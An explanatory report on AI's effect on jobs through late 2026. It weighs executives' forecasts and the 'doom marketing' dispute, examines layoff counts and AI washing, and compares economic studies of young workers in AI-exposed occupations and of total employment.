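Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted a much earlier date. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks. Speaking of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, he said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. That period ends between February and August 2027.

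Suleyman was talking about tasks, but the coverage often reported his prediction as one about jobs. Fortune (2026) said law and business graduates had 18 months until they were "out of luck", and a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2026) described jobs "completely absorbed by AI". Even the prediction about tasks would be hard to fulfil. In November 2026, after a year of rapid progress, the best AI agent still failed more than half of the Remote Labor Index's projects. For the tasks to be "fully automated", thousands of firms would also have to hand the work over to AI within the next eight months.

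The deadline for one forecast has already passed. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta and other companies would "probably in 2025" have an AI that could work as a mid-level engineer. A year later, Amodei wrote that AI was producing all or almost all of the code for some engineers, but he still described an AI that could do the whole job as a future development. Zuckerberg's forecast was therefore roughly right about writing code but too early about replacing engineers.

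Sam Altman has been more optimistic than Amodei. Axios cites Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, which says a lamplighter would find today's prosperity "unimaginable". In 2025 he said publicly that AI would take over much of telephone customer support, but he set no date. By June 2026, according to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026), he and Senator Bernie Sanders were discussing a plan to give the public a stake in AI companies. An optimist could support that plan simply as a way of sharing the profits.

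### The charge of "doom marketing"

Amodei gave his May 2025 warning after a day on stage promoting Claude's coding ability. Axios pointed out the irony and summarised the critics' response as "You're just hyping it up." The overlap between prediction and promotion is even clearer in Suleyman's case. According to TechSpot, he said in the same interview as his forecast that Microsoft expected its "professional-grade AGI" to win a large share of business customers.

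AI companies can benefit commercially from predicting job losses. Suppose a bank pays 1,000 junior analysts $60,000 a year each. Software that lets the bank manage with half of them saves it $30 million a year, and the seller can charge up to that amount. An AI company that predicts AI will soon replace analysts everywhere is therefore also telling investors that the market is enormous, and by June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. The accusation that such warnings are marketing is more convincing for job losses than for extinction, because many firms would buy a tool that replaces staff but none would want one that kills its customers.

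Huang says that executives who predict such job losses have a "God complex". The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) reports that he called the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous" and accused the executives of "conflating jobs with tasks", which he said makes it harder for the industry to hire. The distinction between jobs and tasks is fair, but Amodei's forecast was about half of entry-level office jobs, which is far fewer than half of all jobs.

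In September, during the dispute over catastrophic risk, Huang went further and said it made no sense for people to frighten the country about something they were building themselves, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He admitted that he did not know what those reasons were. He was guessing about motive, and he overlooked the obvious possibility that some people expect others to build the technology anyway and would rather do it themselves.

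Hong also quotes Huang's more specific suggestion that AI companies want "to be relieved of the laws we do have". Some evidence supports this. OpenAI asked for protection from state laws in 2025, and the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would have overridden some of those laws. But Anthropic has also asked for mandatory testing and new taxes, which would add to its obligations. Huang has his own interest, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need to grow and would lose sales in a slowdown.

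Luccioni and LaCroix, who criticise the whole industry, also object to Huang's advice to "lean into AI" for the sake of the climate, because it uses a distant benefit to excuse the fossil fuels that data centres burn now. They call the alarm about AI an inverted moral panic because the makers of the product are spreading fear about it themselves. In a typical moral panic, the authorities turn the public against a group with little power. The fear about AI then justifies investment in safer systems, while promises of abundance justify the industry's demand for money and electricity.

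This theory explains why one company might issue both warnings and promises, but it is hard to test because almost anything an AI company says can be interpreted as marketing. The media also have something to gain. UTS notes that the business press covered Suleyman's February forecast again in May, and compares the coverage to tabloid stories about giant sharks.

### Amodei's reply, and how to check it

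Amodei told Bloomberg in April 2026 that he wanted to "push back hard" against the charge that his warnings are marketing. He said he discusses remedies in every interview, that his January essay spends five pages on the difference between tasks and jobs, and that three-second clips on social media make his warnings look like a stunt. In his June essay he wrote that he speaks out so that governments and businesses can adapt, not to be a "prophet of doom". A year earlier he had asked sceptics to consider, "Well, what if they're right?", which is a good reason to examine the forecast but doesn't address his motives.

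His policy proposals are better evidence. He has suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models, and said it was "not in my economic interest". In June, Anthropic also promised $200 million for research on AI's economic effects. But proposing a tax costs nothing unless it becomes law, and $200 million was about 0.02% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation at the time. Spending heavily to get a particular tax through Congress would be more convincing.

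Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) says, "We are not seeking job displacement." Amodei adds that the company helps customers find ways to do more with their existing staff. Anthropic's sales presentations and contracts could confirm this, or show that it attracts customers by promising smaller payrolls.

Anthropic has also published evidence that makes the forecast by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, less frightening. In July 2026 its head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment and that he did not expect a noticeable one within a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, presents this as a rebuttal of Amodei, though a year without such a rise would not refute a forecast that runs to 2030. A company that depended on alarm would have had good reason not to publish McCrory's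 essay, but reassuring findings are useful to a company that fears heavy restrictions.

Lichtenberg offers two explanations for Amodei's softer tone in May. Either he had learned something new, or optimism had become more useful while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon and facing difficult regulators. If he regularly reassured customers and alarmed legislators, that would suggest he was adjusting his forecast to his audience. But one softer appearance before bankers, followed by a return to the warning within about a month, is too little evidence to judge.

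AI companies' private behavior would be more telling than their public statements. Axios reports that other leading AI executives had privately expressed the same fear, which is some evidence, but it doesn't name them. Internal hiring plans would be better evidence, because a company that expected AI to replace junior staff would plan to recruit fewer of them.

Founders of AI companies who predict job losses can be sincere and still be promoting their companies. People who thought AI would become powerful were more likely to start AI companies, so their belief may have come before their financial interest. That interest can still influence which beliefs they state in public, how often they state them, and how dramatic their numbers are.

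### What the layoff counts record

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes the most widely quoted figures on AI layoffs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that American employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), in the trade publication Human Resources Director, warns that the count is therefore not an independent measure of what caused the cuts.

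The totals below come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The AI figures for 2026 come from a Chinese financial site's account of the same report, 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The AI figures for 2025 come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). The May figures come from CME Group (2026). The August to October figures are what remains after subtracting November and the January–July totals in Human Resources Director.

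| Period | Announced cuts | Credited to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| August–October 2026 | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

AI-credited job cuts rose more than sixteenfold between October and November. AI's ability to replace workers did not improve that much in a month, so the jump must reflect announcements by a few large employers. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said consumer products makers and insurers had begun to cite AI in their long-term plans. Those two industries announced 22,518 cuts in November, enough to account for the whole AI figure.

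Procter & Gamble, for example, announced in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. A plan like this enters the count of announced job cuts all at once, although the company would cut the jobs over several years and might keep them if the plan changes. The plan also covers automation in general, which in a factory may mean conveyor belts and robots that have little to do with recent AI. Inland News Today says that employers "shed" 75,321 jobs in November, but that figure covers announced plans.

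The 41% fall in total job cuts is weak evidence that AI is harmless to jobs. Government accounted for more than half of the decline, as its cuts fell by 92% after an unusual wave in 2025. Announced cuts in technology rose by 16%.

Cuts that employers attributed to other reasons fell by half, from about 1.12 million to 550,000, which would have raised AI's share even if the number of cuts attributed to AI had not changed. Some companies may be replacing workers with AI, while others may be citing AI for cuts they would once have attributed to restructuring, the most common reason in November 2025. The number of cuts attributed to AI would be the same in either case.

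State layoff notices are a more reliable record of the layoffs themselves. Federal law generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff, and many states publish the notices. They list the employer, place, date and number of workers, but employers usually do not have to explain why they are cutting jobs. New York added a question about automation to its form in 2025, but the state relies on employers to answer accurately. The notices also miss small layoffs and jobs that employers leave unfilled, which may be where AI has its earliest effects.

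### AI washing

AI washing means crediting AI for layoffs that have other causes. Chief executives are tempted to do this because citing weak sales worries investors, and citing over-hiring means admitting their own mistake. Blaming AI makes the same cut sound like a plan for higher profits, and if the company sells AI, the layoff also advertises the product. Over-hiring was one cause of recent layoffs. In Bloomberg's *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (2025), Andy Challenger said that some industries were "correcting after the hiring boom of the pandemic".

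It is unclear whether investors reward this. Luccioni and LaCroix cite early reports that layoffs raised share prices, and a later study in which 56% of companies that announced staff reductions saw their shares fall over the following months. That figure is close to half, and it means little without a comparison with the rest of the market. Executives can still be tempted if they expect a reward, even if investors don't provide one.

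Some employers that wrongly credit AI for layoffs are making an honest mistake. Luccioni and LaCroix describe research in which managers thought AI had made their staff more productive, while the workers reported longer hours and no such improvement. In a separate experiment, programmers expected AI tools to speed up their work by 24% but took 19% longer. The tools date from early 2025 and today's are far better, but the experiment shows how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their work. A manager who overestimates AI in this way could sincerely credit it for layoffs.

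AI can also cause a layoff without doing anyone's work. A company may cut staff to pay for computing, or because it expects AI to be able to do their work next year. In either case the company can accurately give AI as the reason, but the layoff is not evidence that AI has replaced anyone.

Reporters sometimes attribute layoffs to AI themselves. In May 2025, Axios listed cuts of 6,000 jobs at Microsoft, 1,500 at Walmart and 500 at the security company CrowdStrike among signs that large companies were pulling back as AI advanced. CrowdStrike was the only one of the three employers that Axios quoted mentioning AI.

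Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the count is AI washing. Even if AI caused every job cut credited to it in 2026, those cuts would average about 13,000 a month, in a country where employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that talk of AI replacing workers en masse does not match the labour data. The publication suggests testing employers' claims by whether they can name the work that AI is changing, and says a plan that doesn't identify that work "looks a lot like plain cost cutting".

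### Replacement in practice

An employer's announcement that AI replaced workers is not enough to verify the claim. The employer would also have to show which tasks AI took over, how much of the work it now handles and whether people had to come back to do it.

In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff union replied that calls were increasing, and within weeks the bank admitted an error and reversed the decision.

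The Swedish payments company Klarna had a better case because it published figures. In early 2024 it said its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 its chief executive conceded that the focus on cost had lowered quality. The company began recruiting people for customer service again but kept the chatbot.

AI may also take over part of a job while the employee stays. Andy Challenger described a large company whose AI answers employees' questions about the handbook and benefits, leaving human resources staff more time to talk to them about their careers. Layoff counts would not include that change, even if the company later hired fewer human resources staff.

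## What has happened to young workers and exposed occupations

Employers' accounts of why they cut jobs are unreliable, so economists look for AI's effect in payroll records, household surveys and job advertisements. Several American studies have found that young people's job prospects have worsened in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Economists disagree about how much they have worsened and whether AI is the reason.

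### How researchers look for an effect

No official record shows which jobs AI has taken over, so researchers score occupations by their AI exposure and compare how employment changed in more and less exposed ones after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This comparison removes the effect of shocks that hit all occupations equally, such as a general slowdown, but not of shocks that hit exposed occupations harder. Many researchers therefore also compare young workers with older ones. Others compare occupations within the same company, which removes the effect of any shock to the whole company.

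The most widely used exposure score divides each occupation into tasks and rates how much GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could speed up each one. Meng and Chen (2026) explain in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* that a task counts fully if the model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need additional software to do so. An occupation with ten equally important tasks would score 0.6 if GPT-4 could speed up four of them this much on its own and another four with additional software.

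That score measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Anthropic's economists count a task only if people also use Claude for it at work. They give full weight to tasks Claude does alone and half weight to tasks it assists with. Their measure is closer to actual practice but reflects one company's product. Neither score shows whether a particular employer uses AI.

Some rankings of occupations by AI exposure are counterintuitive. Atkinson and Yamco's *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* divides American occupations into three groups by exposure. The most exposed group includes secretaries and customer service representatives, as expected, but also shop supervisors. Cashiers are in the least exposed group, along with janitors.

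### What a relative decline means

Most published figures are relative declines, which compare employment in exposed jobs with what it would have been had it kept pace with other jobs. In a hypothetical example, three towns each start with 1,000 young workers in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs.

| | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Total | Relative decline in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All towns at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | |
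| Town A later | 1,000 | 1,250 | 2,250 | 20% |
| Town B later | 800 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 20% |
| Town C later | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 18% |

The relative decline is 20% in both Town A and Town B, although Town A gained 250 jobs and Town B lost 200. In Town C, 100 young people who would have taken exposed jobs took other jobs instead. The relative decline there is 18%, although only 10% of the exposed jobs disappeared, because each of these young people made the exposed group smaller and the other group larger.

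The best-known American figures look most like Town C. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Total employment for the age group fell only about 2%, because growth in the other occupations made up for most of the loss.

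### "Canaries in the Coal Mine"

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University used monthly records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million Americans, to follow a fixed set of employers that together had between 3.5 and 5 million workers. ADP helps fund their laboratory and had the right to check the paper for confidential information.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the whole sample rose about 6% from November 2022, and about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employment of experienced workers grew about as fast in exposed occupations as in others. The gap among young workers opened because employers hired fewer of them. Young workers already in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. Base pay changed at about the same rate in exposed and other occupations, but this measure excludes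 bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

In May 2026, Lichtenberg's coverage of David George's essay cited a relative decline of 16%. That figure comes from the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which controlled for shocks to each employer. The first version, in August 2025, reported 13%. The 19% figure comes from a simpler measure without that control, so the sequence of 13%, 16% and 19% makes the gap seem to be growing faster than it is. By the simpler measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

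Estimates that control for employers have become weaker. The economists improved how they match job titles to occupations, then repeated their original calculation. The estimated decline for the most exposed fifth of occupations is now about 5%, which is less than half the original estimate and could be due to chance. For the next most exposed fifth, it is about 12% and still statistically significant. With looser rules about which employers to include, the decline for the most exposed fifth is about 7% and significant. These results still show a decline, but the 19% headline figure comes from a version that does less to rule out trouble at particular employers.

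### Other studies of junior hiring

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) identified companies that had adopted generative AI by searching job advertisements for posts dedicated to building it into a company's work. They found about 10,400 adopters among more than 280,000 companies, and took the employment histories of some 65 million workers from LinkedIn profiles. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed similar trends at adopters and other companies. From early 2023 it fell at adopters relative to the others, while senior employment kept growing. The relative decline came mainly from adopters hiring fewer juniors. Adopters also removed tasks that AI could do from their advertisements for junior posts.

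Experiments have usually found that AI helps inexperienced workers most, but this doesn't necessarily make employers want more of them. Hosseini and Lichtinger explain that if AI takes over some junior tasks and speeds up the rest, a company needs fewer juniors unless they can also take over work from seniors. They found little sign in the job advertisements that juniors were doing this.

*You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses official records that link workers to employers. These records cover far more of the economy than one payroll company's data, but they list each worker's industry rather than occupation. Hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but it was measured against a workforce that had shrunk.

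Two studies come from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Atkinson and Yamco used the government's monthly household survey and found that young people were finding it harder to enter exposed occupations from outside the workforce, but found no rise in layoffs. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced the total number of online job advertisements in Texas by 2.6% in 2025, and by much more in the most exposed occupations.

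In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) found slower hiring of young people into the most exposed occupations but no effect on unemployment there. They call the hiring result "barely statistically significant" and say that errors in the survey could explain it. According to TechInformed, Anthropic corrected a chart that had swapped the labels for the most exposed and unexposed workers.

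| Study | Decline | What declined | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 19% | Employment at ages 22–25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations | The same age group in other occupations |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | 9% after six quarters | Junior employment at companies that adopted AI | Junior employment at other companies |
| *You’re (not) Hired* | 12% after ten quarters | Employment at ages 22–24 in the most exposed industries | Stable employment in less exposed industries |
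| Dodini and Smith | 8% by early 2025 | Texas job advertisements | Occupations in the same industry with ten percentage points fewer automatable tasks |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | 14% | Hiring of young workers into exposed occupations | Hiring into unexposed occupations |

These percentages measure different things, so averaging them would be misleading. The studies also aren't fully independent, since several use the same exposure score and all cover the same unusual years. Still, payrolls, LinkedIn profiles, official records and job advertisements have different weaknesses, and a flaw in one could not produce the decline in all the others.

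The decline has had little effect on unemployment. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that it could have added at most 0.1 percentage points to the national rate by September 2025. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) covers June to August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work and AI was already common in workplaces. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when Fairlie and Wu included people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed.

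This contradicts a warning from Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment firm BlackRock, that the year's graduates could face their highest unemployment rate in years. But it is compatible with the payroll study, because a graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a shop still counts as employed.

Results from other countries are mixed. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. But fewer contracts were ending too, and companies that used AI intensively employed about as many people as others. Meng and Chen cite Danish research that found no decline in early-career employment specific to workplaces that had adopted AI.

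### Rival explanations

ChatGPT's effect on junior hiring is hard to isolate because several other changes around the time of its release could each have reduced that hiring without AI. The Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since March 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, a tax change had made software development more expensive, and remote work had made it easier to send jobs abroad.

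Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explain the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. After they controlled for how strongly each occupation had responded to past rate changes, the gap stayed at about 18 percentage points. One reason is that some of the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, have little exposure to AI. But the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of rates on office work.

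Timing is therefore the better argument against the interest-rate explanation, since the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. *You're (not) Hired* still attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to interest rates, which makes them a plausible contributor but not the main cause. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no evidence that changes in rates affected junior workers differently at companies that adopted AI.

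The gap barely changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology companies and then computer occupations, which is evidence against the technology industry's hiring boom and bust as the cause. The result also counts against the tax explanation. From 2022, American companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they paid it, and this rule mattered most to the excluded employers. The gap also continued to widen after Congress restored the deduction for domestic research in July 2025. Dodini and Smith's comparison of occupations within the same industry is further evidence that a slump confined to technology does not explain the gap.

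The pandemic boom reached beyond technology, however. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed. It had lost that gain by November 2022, and a simple return to normal would have ended there, but it then fell about another 17 points relative to the least exposed. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found similar trends at AI adopters and other firms before 2023, which counts against the idea that the decline at adopters had already begun.

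Offshoring and remote work are harder to rule out, because many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern in jobs that people usually cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so offshoring cannot explain all of it. But other economists who studied online professional profiles found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence linking graduates' unemployment in 2026 to occupations suited to remote work.

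Adjusting for education changes the results most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap halves to about 9 points. In another version of their sample, it falls to about 6 points and is no longer statistically significant. The smaller figures are the right ones if something other than AI has hurt graduates, such as poor teaching during the pandemic. But AI may threaten graduates' jobs because universities teach the kind of written knowledge that AI reproduces well. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figure is closer to the truth. The payroll records alone cannot show which interpretation is correct.

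Weak hiring also hurts young people, because they have no job to hold on to. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes much of graduates' difficulty to a low rate of hiring. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, tests several explanations together, including falling demand for labour and rising demand for AI skills. According to Higher Ed Dive, it attributes about a third of the rise in unemployment at ages 18–24 to the demand for AI skills. That would be an effect of AI on the skills employers want, but it does not show that AI was doing young people's work.

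Meng and Chen provide the strongest historical reason for caution about blaming AI. Using official industry records, they estimate that young people's employment in exposed industries fell about 16% by late 2025, relative to other industries and to older workers. By the same calculation, it fell about 15% in the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% in the recession of 2008–2009. Both recessions came long before generative AI, so the pattern can arise without it. But in both, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, whereas their employment held up this time. The recent decline is also larger than in most past periods without a downturn.

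Meng and Chen find a relative decline of about 12% in the household survey, although the number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed. When they give every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the decline shrinks to about 2% and could be due to chance.

The size of the payroll result is also uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their records with a large Census Bureau survey for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 in the survey. The results match closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. The decline is therefore better established for offices than for the whole economy, and the 19% figure does not necessarily apply to all young Americans.

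### Automating and augmenting uses

A task gets the same exposure score whether AI replaces the worker or helps them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used Anthropic's data on Claude conversations, which distinguish automation (handing Claude a whole task) from augmentation (working on it with Claude).

Employment growth at ages 22–25 was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where the share of automating use was one standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) higher. The link weakened steadily with age and was close to zero for workers over 50. More augmenting use had no clear link to employment growth among young workers but was linked to about 2 points more growth at ages 41–49. Newer data on Claude use gave similar results.

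This is the most direct evidence that AI is involved, because interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain why employment would depend on how people use Claude. But Claude itself classifies the conversations, and its users may not be typical. The distinction can also change as models improve. An accountant who checks every step of Claude's work today might hand over the whole task next year.

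The economists suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, and makes experience more valuable. Employment has grown more slowly for young workers in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, and faster for experienced workers in occupations that rely on practice. Only the result for experienced workers holds once the economists control for education.

### Software developers

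Both sides cite software development, but they often refer to different workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures monthly, shows large declines in employment among developers aged 22–25, modest declines among those slightly older and growth among the rest. In his essay for Andreessen Horowitz, George cites growth in software jobs as a whole since early 2025. Both can be right if companies are hiring experienced developers but fewer beginners.

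Measured job losses also depend on which job title is counted. *AI and Entry-Level Jobs* (Laurent, 2026), a report from the AI vendor IntuitionLabs, cites figures showing that employment of programmers fell 27.5% between 2023 and 2025, while employment of software developers fell only 0.3%. In official statistics, "programmer" generally means someone who writes code to another person's design, and "developer" means someone who also designs the software. An advocate could cite the programmer figure as evidence that software jobs are collapsing, or the developer figure as evidence that they are stable.

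George adds in a footnote that unemployment among young software engineers has returned to its trend, and infers that those who lost their jobs found work elsewhere. But as Atkinson and Yamco point out, the household survey records unemployed people under their last occupation. A computer science graduate who has never worked as a programmer is therefore not counted as an unemployed programmer. If the main problem is that employers are not hiring beginners, this unemployment rate would not show it.

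Meng and Chen cite research linking adoption of Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. Some employers may use AI to get more from beginners while others use it to avoid hiring them, and totals for the whole occupation would not show the difference.

### How each side quotes the studies

George concedes that exposed entry-level jobs are an exception, but says the same researchers also found growth in entry-level jobs that AI augments and in those it does not affect. The statistically clear gains from augmentation went to workers over 40. Unaffected jobs did grow, but the gap is the difference between those jobs and exposed ones, so their growth doesn't make the gap less worrying for someone who trained for an exposed job.

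He also moves quickly to total employment, where effects on this group are hard to see. People aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample. To his credit, he mentions general hiring trends as a possible cause, as the Stanford economists do.

Headlines have overstated the same research in the other direction. Mousicos (2025) presented a correlation as a cause in *AI Has Caused Entry-Level Employment to Drop, Says Study*. A year later, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) called their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Within two weeks, Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) again presented AI as the cause.

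The headline of Munis (2026), *Gen Zers are paying the price for lack of experience*, continues "as AI takes their jobs" and attributes the warning to the Dallas Fed. In their Dallas Fed analysis, Atkinson and Yamco had found that young people were failing to get jobs rather than losing them, and warned that AI might not be the reason. Fort Worth Inc. credited the Dallas Fed with a 13% figure that Atkinson and Yamco had only quoted from Stanford, so a reader who also saw the figure credited to Stanford might count it as two separate results.

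The Stanford study is easy to quote accurately but selectively. An optimist can cite its finding of no widespread job losses, and a pessimist can cite the 19% figure. Either may omit the dashboard's finding that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. The laboratory thinks other causes probably explain most of what happened earlier, a period the 19% figure includes because it counts from November 2022.

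The early start is also hard to explain in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study. They found that within months of ChatGPT's release, junior employment was falling at companies that adopted AI, before most companies could have automated much. They suggest that companies stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over soon, but they could not test this. If so, some young people may have missed out on jobs because of forecasts about AI, before it could do the work, and hiring could recover where employers expected too much.

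The figures are far from Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs by 2030. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the relative decline among young workers in exposed occupations grew by about four percentage points. At that pace it would reach 50% in about 2033, and even that would not necessarily mean that half the jobs had gone. For his forecast to come true, the decline would have to speed up considerably. The payroll data end in June 2026, five months before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, so they cannot show whether the decline has sped up since then.

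## What has happened to employment as a whole

Young workers in exposed occupations are a small part of the labour force, so their prospects can worsen without much change in the national totals. By December 2026, studies of whole economies had found little effect on total employment. Some office industries had weakened, while data centre construction had created jobs for builders and electricians.

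### The occupational mix

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, tracks the share of workers in each occupation. In an article for Brookings, a Washington think tank, its researchers argued that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations most at risk.

The Lab uses a dissimilarity index, which is the share of workers who would have to change occupations to restore the earlier mix. If an economy goes from 40 clerks and 60 carers to 35 clerks and 65 carers, five of the 100 workers would have to switch back, so the index is 5%. The Lab compares the change since ChatGPT's release with the changes that followed the arrival of computers and the internet.

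After 33 months, in the summer of 2025, the researchers found a broadly stable labour market. They reached much the same conclusion in June 2026, according to *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (Kelly, 2026). Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It* reports that the newer data, which ran to March 2026, showed no statistically significant fall in employment in the most exposed sectors. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that the mix of jobs changed somewhat faster in AI's first months than it had with earlier technologies, but not by enough to suggest a major break.

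This is good evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the labour market. But the index would miss employers that keep their experienced accountants but stop recruiting new ones, unless the total number of accountants changed noticeably. It would also miss job losses spread evenly across all occupations. The resemblance to computers is only partly reassuring, because computers eventually changed the occupational mix a great deal.

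### The Danish study

A national average combines businesses that use AI with businesses that don't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) separates them. With Denmark's statistics office, the two economists surveyed workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, journalists, office clerks and teachers. In the 2024 survey, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded. The economists linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation.

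They then used difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups changed over time. In late 2024, chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools earned about 9% more than comparable workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. These users had already been earning that much more before ChatGPT existed, so comparing only 2024 pay would overstate the chatbots' effect. After ChatGPT's release, pay rose at about the same rate in both groups, so the estimated effect on pay was zero.

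The estimate is precise enough to rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2% in either direction. There was also no detectable effect on people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect, although these estimates are less precise. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and lost staff at about the same rate as those that did not.

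Chatbots did change people's work. At workplaces that promoted the tools, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI's output. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other work, which helps explain why their recorded hours stayed the same. Users were also more likely to have moved into a new occupation. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but too few people moved to raise the average.

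Denmark is a useful comparison for the United States because its employers can hire and fire fairly easily and its workers took up chatbots about as quickly. However, the comparison of individual workers covers only people who still had one of these jobs when the economists drew their sample, so it would miss anyone a chatbot had already replaced. The comparison of workplaces is better in this respect because it includes people who had left.

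Comparing AI users with non-users misses any change that affected both groups. If every employer hired fewer people because it expected AI to improve, for example, the two groups would look the same. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore checked the exposed occupations as a whole and found that these occupations' share of all Danish hours and earnings had stayed at about 20%, so a large undetected effect is unlikely.

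Humlum and Vestergaard called an earlier version *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. The new title emphasizes changes within jobs more, but the employment records in the March 2026 version still end in December 2024. The study therefore provides strong evidence about the first two years of chatbots but little about the AI agents of late 2026.

### What a null result can mean

Researchers call a finding of no measurable effect a null result. It may mean that AI has had no effect on employment, that the effect is too small to detect in the data, or that it has not happened yet.

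Studies differ in how small an effect they can detect. If everyone in the exposed Danish occupations had used chatbots and lost 2% of their earnings as a result, total Danish earnings would have fallen by about 0.4%. The Danish study cannot rule out a loss slightly smaller than that, but it does rule out anything like the collapse some people feared.

National employment figures in America are less sensitive. In June 2026 Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, estimated that AI was costing about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affected, after allowing for gains. At that rate, the loss would be 132,000 jobs a year, less than 0.1% of American employment. The official estimate of each month's change in employment has a margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs, so economists could not detect a loss of 11,000 in it even if Goldman's estimate was exactly right.

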